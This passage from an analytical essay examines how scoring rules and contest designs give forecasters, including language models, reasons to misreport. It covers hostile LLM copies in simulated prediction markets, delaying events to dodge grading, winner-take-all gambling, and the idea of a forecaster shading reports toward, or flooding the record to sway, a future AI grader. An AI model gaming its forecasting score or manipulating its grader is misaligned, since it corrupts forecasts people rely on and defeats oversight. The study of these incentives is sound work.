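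Evidence on AI traders is mixed and comes from simulations. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small Llama model bet on quiz questions with two possible answers. The copies made such similar mistakes that, by the paper's formula, ten were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more did not help. If a market's protection depends on the number of independent traders, a crowd of copies protects it much less than the crowd's size suggests.

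Begin and colleagues also told some of the copies to bet against the truth. With five honest and five hostile copies, the market was right on 59% of questions, compared with 70% for one honest copy alone. When the hostile copies were given a rule to skip trades that were too expensive, they skipped about 45% of their trades, and accuracy in markets with eight hostile copies out of ten rose from 55% to 77%. But the experimenters supplied that rule, and a manipulator who earns a reward elsewhere may accept the losses. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated such manipulators, without language models, in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. The simulated markets generally corrected themselves, but bettors with large budgets could still distort prices.

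*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes another simulation, in which prices moved closer to an asset's fair value as language models replaced traders who acted at random. Those models had accurate information about the fair value, which traders betting on a ten-year political question do not have. None of these experiments gave an AI a forecasting grade that it could improve by trading.

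A forecaster who can report more than once may also mislead the market now to profit later. In an example from *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018), an expert gets one clue on Sunday and another on Tuesday, and the public gets one on Monday. Each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same unknown amount, so anyone who has both a high clue and a low one can work out the exact answer. Staying silent on Sunday, rather than sharing the first clue, raises the expert's chance of being first to announce the answer on Tuesday from 25% to 75%. Ban proves that if rewards for later reports shrink steeply enough, reporting honestly and promptly is the best strategy in most such settings, though not in this one, where two clues can reveal the exact answer.

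### Moving the date

A forecaster who can affect when an event happens may be able to choose whether the forecast is scored. Suppose the grader drops questions that are still unresolved on grading day, and a company's adviser has forecast a 10% chance of a merger. If the merger is now certain, the adviser can avoid a penalty of 0.81 by delaying the announcement until after grading day. An adviser who had forecast 90% would want the merger announced before then.

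Good Judgment Open's average gives early closures too much weight and can also reward delay. Suppose a forecaster says 30% for two weeks, then learns that the event is certain and switches to 100%. Their average score is 0.49 if the event happens at once, and a better 0.04 if it happens after 26 weeks.

Weighting by planned length preserves the incentive to report honestly, but forecasters still have a stake in the date. On a year-long Metaculus question, a correct 80% forecast scores far higher if the event happens late in the year than if it happens after two weeks, so the forecaster should prefer a delay. With a Brier score weighted in the same way, the penalty is 0.0015 for the early event and 0.04 for the late one, so the forecaster should prefer the early one. The preference reverses because zero is the best possible Brier score but an unimpressive Metaculus score.

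Corrections for censoring don't solve this, because they all assume that the end of observation is independent of when events happen. In the ten-year example, ten of the 100 young questions had resolved "yes" by grading day. Suppose people involved in those events had delayed all ten until the following week. The chance of an event within ten years would still be 40%, but a forecast of about 37% would now get the best right-censored log score, and also the best Brier score with censoring weights estimated from the data. No one could detect the delay from the records, because ten delayed events look the same as ten events that were never going to happen early.

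These incentives follow from the formulas, but how often anyone acts on them is unknown. The people who know most about an event can often delay it, and the creators of most Manifold markets also resolve them. Keeping the grading date secret would help, because nobody could time an event to fall just after that date, but it would not stop someone from hurrying an event to get it graded sooner.

### Risk, outside interests and impatience

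Under a proper score, a forecaster who wants the highest average score does best by reporting its true belief, but people often prefer a safer payment to a higher average. For example, a forecaster might be paid $100 times one minus the Brier score and value money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less. If this forecaster believes an event is 80% likely, the best report is about 74%, which earns less if the event happens but more if it doesn't. Ban notes that researchers have found ways to correct scores for known attitudes to risk. A simpler fix is to pay with a chance of winning a fixed prize, with the chance set by the score. The forecaster then wants the highest chance of winning, whatever its attitude to risk. A language model trained to raise its average reward isn't averse to risk unless the training program makes it so.

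Outside interests can distort a forecast, for example when a forecaster wants readers to believe something. If each percentage point added to the published forecast earns the forecaster 20 cents, and the Brier penalty is multiplied by $100, the best report is ten points above the forecaster's belief. Multiplying the penalty by $1,000 instead would cut the exaggeration to one point. Rasooly and Rozzi mention a similar motive in betting markets, where politicians used to bet on themselves to make their chances look better.

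The other distortion needs no readers. If money is worth v₁ to the forecaster when the answer is "yes" and v₀ when it is "no", and the payments are small, the best report is

b·v₁ / (b·v₁ + (1 − b)·v₀).

The formula is the same as the one for dropped questions in the first section, with the value of the reward in place of the chance of being graded. Someone who would lose their job if a factory closed might value money twice as much in that case. If they believe the chance of closure is 30%, their best report is 46%. Like a small insurance policy, the higher report earns them more if the factory closes and less if it stays open.

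Impatience has the same effect when one answer can come sooner. Sempere and Lawsen quote one of the top 1% of forecasters on CSET-Foretell, commenting on whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook within four years. A "yes" could bring points soon, but a "no" would take years, and the forecaster wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". That makes v₀ zero, so the best report is 100% whatever the forecaster believes. Ordinary impatience distorts the report less. If "yes" is rewarded at once, "no" is rewarded after five years, and the forecaster discounts the future by 5% a year, a belief of 30% becomes a report of 35%. Holding back all rewards until the deadline removes this distortion but makes them less attractive.

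### Prizes for coming first

Many contests reward only the best entrants, and leaderboards in effect do the same. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 or 2024 who gives each party a 50% chance of winning the next US presidential election and must answer many questions about 2025 that depend on the winner. Suppose each event has a 90% chance if the Republican wins and a 10% chance if the Democrat wins. The honest forecast for every question is 50%. A gambler instead assumes that the Republican will win and answers 90% to every question.

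| Strategy | Average Brier score if the Republican wins | If the Democrat wins | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 50% on each question | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gamble, 90% on each question | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The gamble is much worse on average. But with nine honest rivals, an honest entrant has about a one in ten chance of first place, and the gambler has about one in two. More questions make no difference, because they all depend on the same election.

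The incentive to distort forecasts is weaker when questions are independent, but it remains. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster in a five-question contest against about 30 others. It finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time when it distorted two of the five. Distorting one forecast in a contest of about ten questions helped much less.

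Some forecasters have won contests by choosing answers to maximize their chance of winning, rather than the chance that each answer was right. The winner of a 2022 contest admitted to doing this, according to Paleka and colleagues. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) quote the winner of a 2017 college basketball contest, who built one model of the games and another of what competitors would submit.

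They also prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly best. A contest has only a limited number of possible winners, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some different reports must lead to the same result. Their solution is a lottery. If each score is one minus the Brier score and there are n entrants, an entrant's chance of winning the prize is

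(1 + own score − average score of the others) / n.

In the lottery, the entrants' chances of winning add up to 100%, and each entrant's chance rises in line with its own proper score, so an honest report gives the best chance. Suppose one forecaster believes 80% and a rival reports 90%. In an ordinary contest, an honest report has a 20% chance of winning, because it wins only if the event does not happen, while any report above 90% has an 80% chance. In the lottery, an honest report has a 50.5% chance and a report of 95% has a 49.4% chance. The lottery also works for forecasters who dislike risk, since everyone prefers a higher chance of the prize.

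However, the lottery often picks the wrong person. A forecaster who is always right wins only 12.5% of the time against nine who score 0.25. For independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery on each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But this version guarantees honesty only if learning one answer wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. In the election example, it would change them, and with enough questions the gambler again wins about half the time. The single lottery still guarantees honesty there, but skill has only a small effect on who wins.

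Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models gamble in this way, partly because their forecasts aren't very consistent with each other. A developer can get the same result by accident. If some versions of a model lean Republican and others lean Democratic, and the developer keeps the one with the best score, that version will probably be overconfident about whichever outcome came true. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, with new starting dates and new questions, so that a single election is a surprise in only one of them.

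### Leaving the grading to a later AI

People may never be able to check the answers to some questions, such as how many lives a rejected policy would have saved. One proposal is to record today's forecasts and have a much more capable AI grade them in ten or twenty years. It could read everything written in the meantime and estimate what a well-informed forecaster should have said.

The AI grader's judgment would stand in for the outcome, so honest reporting is the forecaster's best strategy only if it expects that judgment to be unbiased. A forecaster that thinks the grader will share its makers' opinions has an incentive to shade its report toward those opinions. It might also try to influence the grader by filling the public record with arguments for its own side, much as a trader might trade to move a price. Both are conjectures, since nobody has yet run such a scheme long enough to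 evaluate it.

A more immediate objection is that forecasters may make less effort if their forecasts might never be graded. Suppose a day of research costs a forecaster $30 worth of time and raises the expected prize by $50. If there is a 20% chance that nobody ever grades the forecast, the research is worth $40, and the forecaster still does it. At 50% it is worth $25, and the forecaster guesses instead. A chance of never being graded therefore reduces the expected reward for effort by the same percentage. If grading takes ten years, forecasters also go that long without feedback to learn from, and organizers can't use it to find out whom to trust.

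Under the tax, honest reporting is best only if the forecast is equally likely to be graded whichever answer turns out to be right. Forecasts about a catastrophe are less likely to be graded if it happens. Suppose a forecaster believes a disaster has a 20% chance of happening, and expects a 10% chance of being graded if it happens and a 100% chance if it doesn't. The forecaster then does best by reporting 2.4%.

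A forecaster may still have reason to stake money on a prize they might not live to collect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone dies next week, and a $50 investment pays $70 in two weeks. On paper, the investment loses $15 on average. But someone who wouldn't have spent the $50 by then gives up nothing if everyone dies, and gains $20 otherwise. This reasoning doesn't apply to time, which the forecaster gives up in either case.

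A language model in training doesn't weigh its time in this way, but an outcome known only in 2040 still comes too late to train a model in 2026. Its developer would have to train it on a present-day guess at that outcome, and any errors in the guess would carry over into the training.
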